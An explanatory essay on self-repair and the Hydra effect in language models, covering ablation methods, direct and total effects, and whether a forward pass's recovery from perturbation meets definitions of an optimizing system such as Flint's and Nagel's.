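# Self-repair and the Hydra effect in language models, and whether they make a forward pass an optimizing system

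## How a language model predicts a word, and what ablation measures

Researchers have repeatedly observed self-repair in language models. When they disable a part of the network that other evidence suggests is important while the model processes a text, the prediction changes much less than they expected, because later parts produce different outputs that make up for some of the loss. In the best-known form, the Hydra effect, a later attention layer contributes more to the answer after an earlier one is disabled. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) named it after the monster of Greek myth.

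A year earlier, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, had found the same effect in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model. They studied how it finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. They traced the answer to three attention heads near the end of the network, which they called name mover heads because they pick out the right name earlier in the sentence and copy it to the output. Replacing only what one of these heads sends towards the output, while holding the other attention heads' outputs fixed, sharply cut the model's preference for the right name. But when they disabled all the name movers at once and let the rest of the network run, the preference fell by only 5%.

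So the heads mattered a great deal on one measurement and hardly at all on another. Both results can be correct, because of how the network adds up its answer and what an experimenter does to disable a part.

### From tokens to logits

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To make one such prediction, the model runs each of its layers once, in order, from input to output. This run is called a forward pass. Within a pass, a layer's output can depend on earlier layers but not on later ones.

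The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that may have hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the next steps in the terms that most later work on self-repair uses. The vector at each token position is the start of a residual stream, a running sum to which every layer adds its output. The stream does no processing of its own. A component "reads" from the stream by multiplying the current sum by a matrix of learned weights, and "writes" to it by adding the result of its computation. In the common "pre-norm" design, which *Weight Patching* (2026) describes, each layer reads a normalised copy of the stream and adds its output to the original.

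Attention heads carry information from one token position to another, such as a name from the start of a sentence to its end. A head computes a vector from the stream at the current position and at each earlier one, then takes a weighted average of these vectors. The weights depend on how well the current position matches each of the others. The head multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues showed, by rewriting the usual equations, that the heads within a layer work independently and their outputs add up, so an experimenter can remove one head without changing the others in that layer.

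An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time. It consists of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. Each neuron computes a single number from the stream, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the stream.

After the last layer, the model normalises the stream and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each possible next token a score, called a logit. The softmax turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so only the differences between logits matter. In the sentences about Mary and John, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's, and a difference of that size makes one token about 35 times as probable as the other. Adding the same constant to every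 logit doesn't change the probabilities, so studies of self-repair usually subtract the average logit before comparing logits.

Since the stream is a sum, the logit of a token w is very nearly a sum too:

logit(w) = (e·u + c₁·u + c₂·u + … + cₙ·u) / σ

Here e is the stream's initial vector, c₁ to cₙ are the outputs of all the attention heads and MLP layers at that position, and u is the unembedding vector for w, with the learned weights of the normalisation multiplied in. The dot is the dot product, which is large when two vectors point the same way and negative when they point in opposite directions, so a component can lower a token's score as well as raise it. The scale factor σ comes from the final normalisation. McGrath and colleagues' model uses RMSNorm, where σ is the square root of the average squared entry of the stream. GPT-2 uses an older version, LayerNorm, which also shifts the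 stream so that its entries average zero and adds a learned constant, but the division works the same way.

The value of σ depends on the whole stream, so removing one component slightly rescales all the others' terms. Most studies hold σ at its value from the undisturbed pass when calculating a component's contribution, which makes the formula an exact sum. This choice matters because a change in σ can by itself make up for part of a lost contribution.

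### What goes in the place of a missing part

Ablation means replacing a component's output during a forward pass to remove its contribution. As *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) observes, a component's output has no null value, so ablating it requires substituting another value. Three replacements are common.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. It is the simplest method to carry out, but zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may depend on the missing component's average output as a constant, and zero ablation removes that constant along with the information. Wang and colleagues suspected that this was why their own results with zeros were noisy. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) still uses zero ablation for its main experiments and repeats them with averages as a check.

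Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average output over a reference set of inputs. This removes only the information that varies across the set, so the choice of set determines what the experiment tests. For the sentences about Mary and John, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences built on the same template but with three unrelated names. The replacement for a name mover's output could then still carry the information that a name was due, but not which name. The weakness of this method is that the average may not be an output the component ever gives. For example, later layers may never have received a vector halfway between the ones for "Mary" and "John".

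Resample ablation replaces a component's output with the output the same component gives on a different input. McGrath and colleagues took replacements from 15 other prompts in the same dataset and averaged the effects. The effect varied a good deal between replacements, so the averaging matters. Mean ablation instead averages the outputs first and runs the network once, which can give a different result because the later layers are not linear. McGrath and colleagues thought resample ablation was probably the most principled method because every replacement is a vector that the component actually produces.

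Yet the rest of the network is still processing the original text. One of their prompts asks which sport Honus Wagner played. If a head's output during that pass is replaced with its output from a prompt about a city, the residual stream holds unrelated facts from both prompts, perhaps a combination that no input would produce. Rushing and Nanda (2024) make this point about all kinds of ablation in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. The model was not trained on such states, and some of what looks like repair may be a side effect of them.

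Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, tried to measure how much this matters. They distinguish two ways a replacement can do harm. It deletes information that later components needed, and it may also "spoof" them by inserting information that is false or conflicts with the rest of the stream. They search for the one constant vector that least harms the model's predictions. Like a vector of zeros, this constant carries no information about the input, so they attribute any extra harm from the other methods to spoofing. For the median component on the Mary and John task, the best constant did 11% as much harm as zero ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. The comparison is bound to favour their method, because they chose the constant to minimise this harm. Even so, a large part of the harm from the three usual methods on this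 task seems to come from what they insert rather than what they delete.

How much the choice of replacement changes a result also depends on the experiment. *Through the Looking Glass* compared the three replacements on the same set of components. The result varied by seven points between methods when these components were ablated, and by thirty when everything else was ablated instead. Zero ablation gave the most favorable figure in the second case because it also removed components that had been lowering the correct token's logit, which could then end up higher than in the intact model. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, treat all three replacements as points on one scale, which runs from the intact signal through no signal to the opposite signal.

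### Direct, indirect and total effect

McGrath and colleagues describe their results in terms taken from the study of causation. In an intervention, the experimenter sets one quantity in a system by hand and recalculates what depends on it. In most sciences this is difficult, and researchers have to guess part of the causal structure. In a neural network the experimenter knows every connection, can read every value and can repeat the intervention as often as needed.

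The total effect of ablating a component is the change in the logit when all later components recompute their outputs from the changed stream. Here, a later component "reacts" if its output differs from what it was in the undisturbed pass.

A component's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit with all other components held fixed, the term c·u/σ in the formula above. It therefore excludes these reactions, and one can calculate it from a forward pass without ablating anything. McGrath and colleagues also express it as a change under ablation, the replacement's term minus the original one. If the replacement is a vector of zeros, this change is the direct effect with its sign reversed. If the replacement is an output from an unrelated prompt, the change is usually close to that, since such an output adds little to the token's logit.

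A component's direct and total effects can differ simply because later components use its output. Only components at the final token position have a direct effect on the prediction there; information from earlier positions has to pass through an attention head first. In the 7-billion-parameter model that McGrath and colleagues studied, the early layers had almost no direct effect but a large total effect, because later layers depended on their output.

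The indirect effect is the part of the change that reaches the logit through other components. To measure it, we keep the component at its ordinary output and set the later components to their ablation values. If these are the values they took in the ablated pass, and σ stays fixed, the direct and indirect changes add up to the total change, because the logit is a sum of the components' contributions.

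In the simplest case, shown here with invented numbers, the prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and only three components affect the logit of "Paris". In order, they are attention head A, MLP layer B and attention head C. Their terms before division by σ are 6, 3 and 1, and σ is 2 throughout. A does not write to the directions in the stream that B and C read. The experimenter replaces A's output with zeros.

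| Contribution to the logit of "Paris" | Intact network | A ablated, B and C held fixed | A ablated, B and C free to react |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Logit | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

A's direct effect is 3.0. The logit falls by exactly 3.0 whether B and C are held fixed or recomputed, because their inputs have not changed, so the indirect effect is zero.

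McGrath and colleagues found that in most layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be larger, since ablating A removes A's own contribution and may also disrupt later components, such as B and C, that read A's output.

Two different networks could produce such a result. Suppose A's direct effect on the logit of "Paris" was 3.0, but the logit falls by only 1.0 after the ablation. In one network, C contributed 0.5 before the ablation and contributes 2.5 after it, making up for most of A's lost contribution. In the other, C contributed −2.0 before the ablation, cancelling two thirds of what A wrote, and contributes nothing after it because there is nothing left to cancel. The logit in this second network drops from 2.5 to 1.5. In both networks, the total effect is 1.0 and later changes made up for 2.0.

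In either case, a spare part can take over, or an opposing part can stop contributing, even if nothing in the network depends on how far the answer has moved from where it should be. Recovery after a disturbance is therefore not enough to show that the network is returning to a target, which is the basis of some definitions of an optimizing system. The forward pass may return to a target, or it may only contain spare and opposing parts whose outputs happen to reduce the effect of the disturbance.

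## Optimizing systems defined by recovery from perturbation

Alex Flint used this kind of recovery to define optimization in *The ground of optimization* (2020). On his definition, an optimizing system tends to move towards a small set of states from anywhere in a larger set, and keeps moving towards that small set when something disturbs it along the way. He wanted the definition to cover both a computer program that solves a minimisation problem and a team of people building a house. If someone knocks down a wall at night, the builders put it up again the next day, and some programs similarly correct themselves when someone changes a number in their memory.

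The configuration space is the set of all states the system could be in. For a ball rolling in a valley, these are its possible positions and velocities. Flint includes in the system both the thing doing the optimizing and the thing being optimized, so a computer's configuration space consists of the machine's physical states, not just the possible values of the number it is calculating.

The target set contains the states the system tends towards, such as the ball lying at the bottom of the valley. A valley with several hollows has several target states, and a push may change which one the ball reaches.

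The basin of attraction is the larger set of states from which the system reaches the target set. The ball reaches the bottom from anywhere in the valley, but from beyond the rim it rolls somewhere else. The basin has to be larger than the target set, because otherwise the system only stays where it is, as a rock on a beach stays a rock. Flint gives no figure for how much larger. He counts the universe, which drifts towards disorder, as an extremely weak optimizing system at best, because nearly all its possible states are already highly disordered, so the target set takes up almost the whole basin.

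Finally, a perturbation in flight is a change to the system while it is moving toward its target. If someone moves the ball when it is halfway down, it will still settle at the bottom, but it won't if they turn it into a cube. The definition requires recovery from only some kinds of disturbance.

According to a review published beneath the essay, this last condition looks redundant, because a system that reaches its target from every state in the basin also reaches it from any state in the basin that a disturbance moves it to. This is true if the system has unlimited time, but not if it stops after a fixed number of steps, because a disturbance near the end may leave too few steps for recovery. Flint allows for such cases when he suggests limiting the definition to a finite period.

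### The square root of two

Flint's main example is a program that computes √2 by finding the number x that makes (x² − 2)² as small as possible. The slope of this function at x is 4x(x² − 2). At each step the program subtracts one thousandth of the slope from its current estimate:

x ← x − 0.001 · 4x(x² − 2)

Each step raises a positive estimate that is too low, because the slope there is negative, and lowers one that is too high. The program starts at 1, where the slope is −4, so the first step raises the estimate to 1.004. The program stops when the slope is within 10⁻⁸ of zero.

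Suppose someone pauses the program after 100 steps, when the estimate has reached 1.291, and overwrites it with 3. The slope at 3 is 84, so the next step brings the estimate down to 2.916.

| Steps completed | Estimate, left alone | Estimate, overwritten with 3 after step 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 1.004 | 1.004 |
| 100 | 1.291 | 1.291, then 3.000 |
| 101 | 1.292 | 2.916 |
| 200 | 1.387 | 1.536 |
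| 500 | 1.414 | 1.415 |
| 1,000 | 1.414 | 1.414 |

The program stops after about 1,290 steps if it isn't interrupted, and the interruption adds about 80. Both runs end within a billionth of √2, one just below it and the other just above. Flint observes that the results would agree to the last bit if the program ran to the limit of the machine's precision. Most software doesn't recover like this. If someone overwrites a variable that a web server is using to answer a request, the server will probably crash or send the wrong answer.

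In the program as Flint wrote it, the basin of √2 is smaller than the one he describes, which contains every number the computer can store. An estimate of −1 ends up at −√2, the function's other minimum. At exactly 0 the slope is zero, so the program stops at once. From 30, the next estimate is about −78, and the numbers then grow without limit. The basin still includes every positive number up to 15, which is very large compared with a single target.

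He contrasts the program with two systems that don't recover. If someone moves one of the balls bouncing around a billiard table, they all come to rest in different places. A satellite is much more predictable, since a small push changes its path only slightly, but it stays in the new orbit and has no tendency to return to the old one. (Flint elsewhere gives a satellite as an example of a limit cycle, a repeating path that a system settles into. This doesn't fit his verdict, because a limit cycle draws in neighbouring paths and an orbit does not.)

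### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Flint treats optimization as a matter of degree and proposes three ways to compare systems. One is robustness, which is the number of dimensions along which a system can be disturbed without changing where it is heading, and how large a disturbance it can absorb in each. A ball in a valley recovers from a change of position or velocity, but a fence across the slope will stop it. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom makes the combined system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over the fence. The combined system is also fragile in new ways, since cutting a wire or changing one bit of the robot's code may disable it.

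Duality is the extent to which a system can be separated into an engine that does the optimizing and an object that is optimized. In the program for √2, the estimate is the object and the rest of the code is the engine. Disturbing the estimate does little harm, but disturbing the code usually ruins the result. A tree can't be divided this way. It regrows after losing a branch, and may even regrow from the stump, but no single part does the growing for the rest. Flint concludes that asking whether a particular component is the optimizer often makes no more sense than asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting.

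A system is retargetable if a tiny change can give it a different target set while leaving it just as able to recover. Changing a few numbers in a robot's memory may make it move a vase to a different place in the room, but no tiny change will make a ball roll to a different part of the valley. The program for √2 is partly retargetable. If someone reverses the sign of the step size when the estimate is 1.291, the program climbs the function instead of descending it and settles at 0, a local maximum. It now recovers from disturbances that leave the estimate between −√2 and √2, but from 3 the estimate grows without bound.

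Flint also used the definition to classify AI systems. Following Eric Drexler, who had argued that many useful AI systems are not agents pursuing goals, he placed optimizing systems between AI systems in general and goal-directed agents. His example of an AI system that is not an optimizing system, which he gave without argument, identifies faces by evaluating a feed-forward neural network. A language model's forward pass is the same kind of computation.

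### Improbable results and bottle caps

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Measuring Optimization Power*, had proposed a measure that doesn't involve recovery. One ranks the possible outcomes by how much an agent prefers them, and works out how improbable it was that an outcome at least as good as the actual one would arise by itself. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, write this in bits:

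optimization power of x = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x)

Here P is the default probability, before the agent acts. If an agent gets the second best of eight equally likely outcomes, the probability is 2/8 and the optimization power is 2 bits.

A system can produce an improbable result without being able to recover from perturbation. For example, suppose a program prints a stored copy of √2, correct to eight decimal places. A random number between 1 and 2 would match it about once in 100 million tries, so the program scores about 27 bits. Flint's program scores the same if we round its answer to eight places. But if someone overwrites the stored copy, the printing program prints the wrong number, so it fails Flint's test. Improbability also depends on what an observer assumes. Someone who has read either program expects √2 and finds nothing improbable in the result. One reply,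 in the discussion beneath MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's post, is that the default probability is meant to describe what would happen with no optimizer present, so observers should ignore what they know about the optimizer. That requires describing the world without the optimizer, which may be hard.

Daniel Filan raised another difficulty with definitions based on results. A bottle cap confines water molecules to a very small part of the space they could otherwise occupy, yet it seems absurd to call the cap an optimizer. Flint answers that a capped bottle has no basin beyond its target set. Water already inside stays there, but a molecule moved outside has no tendency to return. This answer depends on what the cap does, as it should, and not on drawing the basin narrowly. If we widen the basin to include water anywhere in a sealed room, the water outside an ordinary capped bottle still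 doesn't go in. If the cap let molecules in but not out, water would gradually collect in the bottle, and the system would meet the definition.

Filan also considered a person's liver, which a definition based only on results might treat as an optimizer of income because the person couldn't earn money without it. Flint answers that the person and the economy together form an optimizing system, and that being necessary to this system doesn't make the liver the part that optimizes.

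*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) excludes the bottle cap differently, by defining an optimizer through its internal workings. It counts a system as an optimizer if the system searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score highly on an objective represented explicitly inside it. A bottle cap doesn't search, but neither does a ball in a valley or a tree, so this definition also excludes two of Flint's clearest examples. A chess program that compares possible moves and picks the highest-scoring one qualifies, even if it can't recover when someone changes a score in its memory. To apply this definition, a researcher has to find the search and the objective inside the system, and seeing the system return to some state after a disturbance is not enough.

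### Feedback and Nagel's three conditions

The idea of defining goals through recovery is much older than the debate about AI. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) identified a class of purposeful behaviour that depends on negative feedback. A homing torpedo, for example, uses signals from the target ship to correct its course. On their account, a process can also have a target without correcting itself along the way, as when a frog strikes at a fly. The strike is too fast for new information about the fly to reach the frog's muscles in time to change the movement.

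Ernest Nagel (1977), in *Teleology Revisited*, gave a stricter account of goal-directed processes in biology. One of his examples is the water content of the blood, which the kidneys lower when it is too high and the muscles raise when it is too low. He set three conditions:

- **Plasticity.** The system can generally reach the goal by alternative paths or from different starting positions.
- **Persistence.** Changes in the system compensate for disturbances inside or outside it, provided these are not too great, and without those changes the disturbances would prevent the system from reaching the goal.
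- **Independence of variables.** The variables that control whether the system reaches the goal are independent of each other. Within limits, any value of one at a given moment is compatible with any value of the others at that moment.

Plasticity corresponds closely to Flint's basin of attraction, and persistence to recovery from perturbation. Persistence is somewhat stricter, because the disturbance must be one that would have prevented the system from reaching its goal if nothing had compensated for it. For example, a building that stays up after losing a decorative column has not shown persistence.

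Flint's definition has no counterpart to independence, which Nagel added to exclude cases like a pendulum. A pendulum swings back when someone pushes it aside, but its displacement fixes the restoring force, so the two cannot vary separately. The same is true of the ball in the valley, which Flint accepts as an optimizing system and Nagel would not. In the blood, the amount of water and the rate at which the kidneys remove it can vary separately, because a diseased kidney may remove too little water however much the blood contains.

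Nagel's condition that the variables be independent is harder to apply to a computer program. While Flint's program runs normally, the estimate completely determines the correction, just as a pendulum's position determines its restoring force. But someone could use a debugger to change the correction without changing the estimate. Whether the variables count as independent therefore depends on whether we consider only the values that occur in normal running or all the values the machine could hold. The condition still marks a real difference between a process that could have responded differently and an opposing force that follows automatically from the disturbance.

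### Orderings instead of targets

Some goals have no final state to return to. Flint mentions a person who wants to make money and has no upper limit on the bank balance that would count as success. *Optimization*, a page by Alex Altair's research group Dovetail, drops the target set for this kind of reason and defines an optimizing system as one whose trajectory goes up a given ordering of its states. Robustness and retargetability become measures of strength for certain systems, along with how far up the ordering the system gets and how long it continues. A system can therefore optimize under this definition without ever recovering from a perturbation.

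An ordering is enough to tell whether a system is moving up it, but not to compare two systems. *Order-theoretic optimization* notes that a comparison typically also requires a probability for each state, a numerical utility, or something similar. Altair reserves utilities for agents, which have to choose between gambles, unlike a ball rolling downhill. Suppose an agent ranks five outcomes from A, the worst, to E, the best. To choose between a 70% chance of D with a 30% chance of B and a 60% chance of E with a 40% chance of A, it needs to know how much better E is than D and how much worse A is than B.

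MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried to bring utilities into Yudkowsky's measure. Utilities have no natural zero or unit, so multiplying them all by ten or adding a constant should not change the score, but it changes the result of several natural formulas. They fixed this in one formula by measuring every utility from the worst possible outcome. That formula's score still changed when they added an imaginary outcome that was extremely bad and had no chance of happening.

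Their follow-up, *Optimisation Measures* (2023), considers a measure that credits an agent only for useful disturbance. It is the size of the smallest change to the default probabilities that would have produced an expected utility at least as high as the agent achieved. An agent that disturbs the world a great deal for a small gain therefore scores low. The post presents its results as evidence against finding a theory of optimization modelled on Claude Shannon's theory of information, which was their original hope. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues define a related measure, of goal-directedness, for causal models and for Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice, and give algorithms for computing it.

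None of these has settled the matter. Dovetail's page *Defining optimization* acknowledges that no formal definition has general acceptance.

### Objections to definitions based on recovery

Some programs solve a minimization problem without moving gradually towards the answer. To minimize x² − 6x + 10, a program can work out that the slope is 2x − 6, set this to zero and solve for x = 3. This is optimization in the ordinary mathematical sense, and Flint's essay begins by describing an optimization algorithm as a program that outputs the solution to such a problem. But if someone changes the 6 in the slope to an 8 before the program solves for x, it returns 4 and never corrects the mistake.

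It is better not to count the solver as an optimizing system in Flint's sense, because solving a problem and recovering from a disturbance are different abilities. A defender of Flint could count it by treating the whole computer as the system, since the memory cell for the answer ends up holding 3 whatever it held at the start, but then any program that writes a fixed number to memory would qualify too. A solver can still be part of a system that recovers. A heating controller that takes a new temperature reading every minute and calculates the best setting will warm a room again after someone opens and closes a window. The recovery comes from the repeated interaction between controller and room, not from any single calculation.

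A program that repeatedly sets a variable to zero causes the opposite problem, because it passes the test too easily. The variable returns to zero whatever value someone writes to it. If it has 64 bits, the basin contains 2⁶⁴ values and the target set contains one. With a 1,000-bit variable the ratio would be far greater, although the task is hardly more difficult. Anyone can increase the ratio for any system by adding variables to its description that reset to zero at every step, since this enlarges the basin but not the target set.

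One response is to require the simplest adequate description of the system, which would rule out variables added only to enlarge the basin, though observers may still disagree about which description is simplest. *Defining optimization* instead accepts the consequence. Dovetail counts simple systems with attractors (states that draw a system in) as optimizers, and regards agents as the more interesting class. The review beneath Flint's essay argues that learning separates agents from the rest, since an agent can steer towards an outcome without knowing in advance what kind of world it is in. Without that distinction, a spreading infection and a warming climate would belong to the same category as a capable AI system. If we accept these replies, calling something an optimizing system conveys little until we also know which disturbances it recovers from. Flint's measure of robustness is more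 informative here than the ratio of basin to target set, because resetting a longer variable to zero doesn't let a program overcome any new kind of obstacle.

The choice of description also matters because the microscopic laws of physics are reversible. *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* points out that two different starting states of an isolated system can therefore never lead to exactly the same final state. A ball settles at the bottom of a valley because friction turns its motion into heat, but the exact motions of the molecules in the ground still depend on where the ball began. The system converges only if our description leaves those molecules out. Flint defines optimizing systems as physically closed, so he needs a simplification like this even for his easiest examples.

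An observer can also choose the target so that a system does or doesn't count as an optimizing system. A satellite doesn't return to its old orbit after a push, but if it is low enough for air to slow it down, it will eventually fall to the ground from any of a wide range of orbits. This makes it an optimizing system whose target set is wreckage on the Earth's surface. If we add thrusters that correct its course, the orbit becomes the target and air resistance becomes the perturbation. Even Flint's billiard table qualifies if the target is for all the balls to be at rest, because friction stops them however often someone moves them. Flint concluded that the table doesn't qualify because he considered where the balls stop.

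If a system has to reach the same target again after a disturbance, Flint's definition usually prevents an observer from choosing the exact state it ended in as the target, because most systems won't return to that state. The observer could still pick a broad target, such as rest or wreckage, after seeing what happened. An experimenter can guard against this by naming the variables, the target set and the disturbances beforehand, and by having a reason for choosing the target other than that the system tends to end up there.

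## Self-repair as a measured quantity

The total effect of ablating an attention head includes the reactions of later components, while the change in the head's direct effect leaves them out. Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the difference between the two changes:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Here Δlogit is the total effect on the logit of the correct next token, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. In their example, a head contributes 0.5 to the logit. Its output is replaced with one from unrelated text that contributes almost nothing, so ΔDE is about −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Changes later in the forward pass made up for 60% of the head's contribution.

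Measured self-repair can also be negative. Some heads lower the correct token's logit, and removing a head with a direct effect of −0.5 should raise the logit by 0.5. If the logit rises by only 0.2, later components have again undone part of the ablation, but the formula gives −0.3. A head with a positive direct effect can produce the same −0.3 if the logit falls by more than the head contributed. Rushing and Nanda call this second case downstream breakage rather than self-repair, because later components perform worse without the head.

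| Head's direct effect | Change in logit | Self-repair | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | No net repair |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 | Partial repair |
| 0.5 | +0.1 | 0.6 | Overcorrection |
| 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.3 | Downstream breakage |
| −0.5 | +0.2 | −0.3 | Partial repair of a negative effect |

The formula gives a net figure. If one later head adds 0.4 more to the logit than before and another adds 0.4 less because it has lost its input, self-repair is zero although both heads reacted. The formula also doesn't distinguish between a spare head taking over, an opposing component weakening and the final normalisation rescaling the residual stream. It covers only direct effects on the logit. If a head matters only because later heads use its output, and another head takes over that role, the formula doesn't show that a lost contribution was repaired.

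### Whole layers in a 7-billion-parameter model

McGrath and colleagues had measured the same thing a year earlier, one layer at a time. Their 32-layer model followed the design and training method of DeepMind's Chinchilla models. They had it complete 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements. For each prompt, they ablated each attention layer and each MLP layer at the final token position, replacing its output with outputs from 15 other prompts. They tracked the logit of the token the intact model ranked highest.

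In one example from "The Hydra Effect", attention layer 18 contributed strongly to the answer before it was ablated. After the ablation, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before, while the contributions of the other attention layers hardly changed. Several later MLP layers had been lowering the answer's logit in the intact model, and they lowered it less after the ablation.

To measure the whole response, McGrath and colleagues compared each later layer's direct effect before and after the ablation and added up the differences:

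compensatory effect = Σ (direct effect after ablation − direct effect before)

The sum runs over all later attention and MLP layers. If the scale factor of the final normalisation stays fixed, the sum equals self-repair as Rushing and Nanda define it.

They reported three figures that are easy to confuse:

- **Slope.** For each attention layer, they plotted the compensatory effect against the layer's direct effect, with one point per prompt, and fitted a straight line. The slope was below one at every layer past layer 13. It gives the extra compensation that comes with each extra logit of direct effect.
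- **Variance explained.** At layer 23, where the fit was best, the line accounted for 92% of the variance. This describes how closely the points follow the line, and a response can be very regular and still very small.
- **Share restored.** At middle layers, where the response was strongest, later changes made up for about 70% of the lost logit. McGrath and colleagues give this figure in their conclusion, without a breakdown by layer.

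Variance explained, slope and share restored can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose an ablation removes direct effects of 1, 2 and 3 logits on three prompts, and later layers restore 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The points lie exactly on a line, so a linear fit explains 100% of the variance, but the slope is 0.2 and the share restored is 20%. If later layers instead restore 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3, the variance explained and the slope are unchanged, but the share restored is 55%. McGrath and colleagues conclude from the slopes that repair is incomplete, which follows as long as the fitted lines pass close to the origin.

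The paper attributes the 92% to the Hydra effect, but a larger contribution from a later attention layer can't explain it. In the paper's breakdown, attention layers produced most of the response when the ablated layer was early, and MLP layers produced more of it as the ablated layer got deeper. At layer 23, where the response was most regular, almost all of it came from MLP layers cancelling less than they had before the ablation.

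Wang and colleagues had suggested that GPT-2 learned to repair itself because it was trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network at each step so that the network learns to work without them. The model in this experiment repaired itself even though DeepMind trained it without dropout or the related method of skipping whole layers, so self-repair doesn't require either. Dropout may still strengthen self-repair in models trained with it.

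It remains unclear why a model would learn to cope with damage that never occurs in use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break a component, in which case a network with some redundancy would do better during training.

### Two ways for a total effect to vanish

McGrath and colleagues also built a toy model to show how a component can have a large direct effect and no total effect. An input u sets the value of a component x, and in the intact network x = u. The output y adds x to the response of a later component, f:

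y = x + f(x, u)

The experimenter ablates x by setting it to 0. For y to stay the same, f has to change by exactly the amount that x lost, and there are two simple ways to arrange this. In erasure, f = −x, so f always cancels x. In substitution, f = 0 as long as x equals u, and f = u otherwise. With u = 3, the values are:

| | x | f | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure, intact | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Erasure, x ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
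| Substitution, intact | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Substitution, x ablated | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The self-repair formula gives 3 in both cases, since the output doesn't change and x lost 3. But in the erasing network, x never affected the output, so there was nothing to repair. In the substituting network, the ablation would have removed the whole output if f had not replaced it. A component can erase x using x alone, but to replace x it needs separate access to u, so the network must keep that information somewhere the ablation doesn't reach.

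The substitution rule restores y only when the ablation is complete. If the experimenter halves x to 1.5, f jumps to 3 and y becomes 4.5. The rule f = u − x gives the same results as substitution at x = 3 and x = 0, but it also keeps y at 3 when x is 1.5. It has no switch, since it always adds u and subtracts x. Comparing only the intact network with a full ablation can't distinguish the two rules.

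Real layers fall between these extremes. They cancel or replace only part of what an earlier layer wrote, and the same ablation often causes both.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Factual prompts are a narrow test, and removing a whole attention layer is a large disturbance. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated individual heads on text from The Pile, the dataset used to train the Pythia models. They tested models ranging from GPT-2 small (about 124 million parameters) to Llama-7B (7 billion). They used a million tokens for the Pythia models and the two smaller GPT-2 models, and fewer for the others.

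A head typically has a sizeable direct effect on only a few tokens. Where its effect is close to zero, there is almost nothing to repair, and including all those tokens would add noise that obscures the result. Rushing and Nanda therefore averaged each head's self-repair over the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was highest. They found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of every model they tested. Because of how the tokens were selected, these averages don't describe self-repair on a typical token.

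In Pythia-1B they also compared the average change in the logit with the average direct effect over all the tokens. Without repair, removing a head should lower the logit by the head's full direct effect. Removing many of the heads lowered it by less, including some in the last layer. Pythia's attention heads and MLPs run in parallel within a layer, so no component comes after the last layer's heads, and only the final normalisation could have reduced the effect of removing them.

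Repair was usually incomplete, so ablating a head still lowered the correct token's logit by a small but noticeable amount on average. The drop varied so widely that Rushing and Nanda rejected any simple rule, such as one that all late heads are 70% repaired. They showed this variation by plotting 5,000 tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M. Two of the heads looked repaired on average, but on individual tokens the repair ranged from far less than the head's direct effect to far more, in which case the ablation improved the prediction. A third head had large direct effects with no clear relation to the change in the logit, which suggests that later changes may have made up for nearly all of its contribution. Rushing and Nanda picked these heads by hand, so the plots don't show how common these patterns are.

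The variation makes it hard to summarise self-repair as a percentage. If a head contributes 0.01 on some token and later changes add 0.05, the head is "500% repaired", and a few such tokens can dominate an average. When Rushing and Nanda estimated how much repair came from normalisation, they limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100. This keeps the average in range, but an average of 30% could then mean either that every token was 30% repaired or that 30% of tokens were fully repaired and the rest not at all.

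Rushing and Nanda observe informally that previous-token heads and induction heads don't appear to be repaired. Previous-token heads pass on information about the preceding token, and induction heads use it to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Rushing and Nanda suggest that models may always need these functions and so have particular heads for them.

Incomplete repair is better than complete repair for researchers who use ablation to find the important parts of a network. A few components matter far more than the rest, so they will usually still rank near the top even if ablation greatly underestimates their importance. Components near the cut-off are ranked less reliably, because the amount of repair varies between heads and can change which ones the researcher keeps.

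### Newer and larger models

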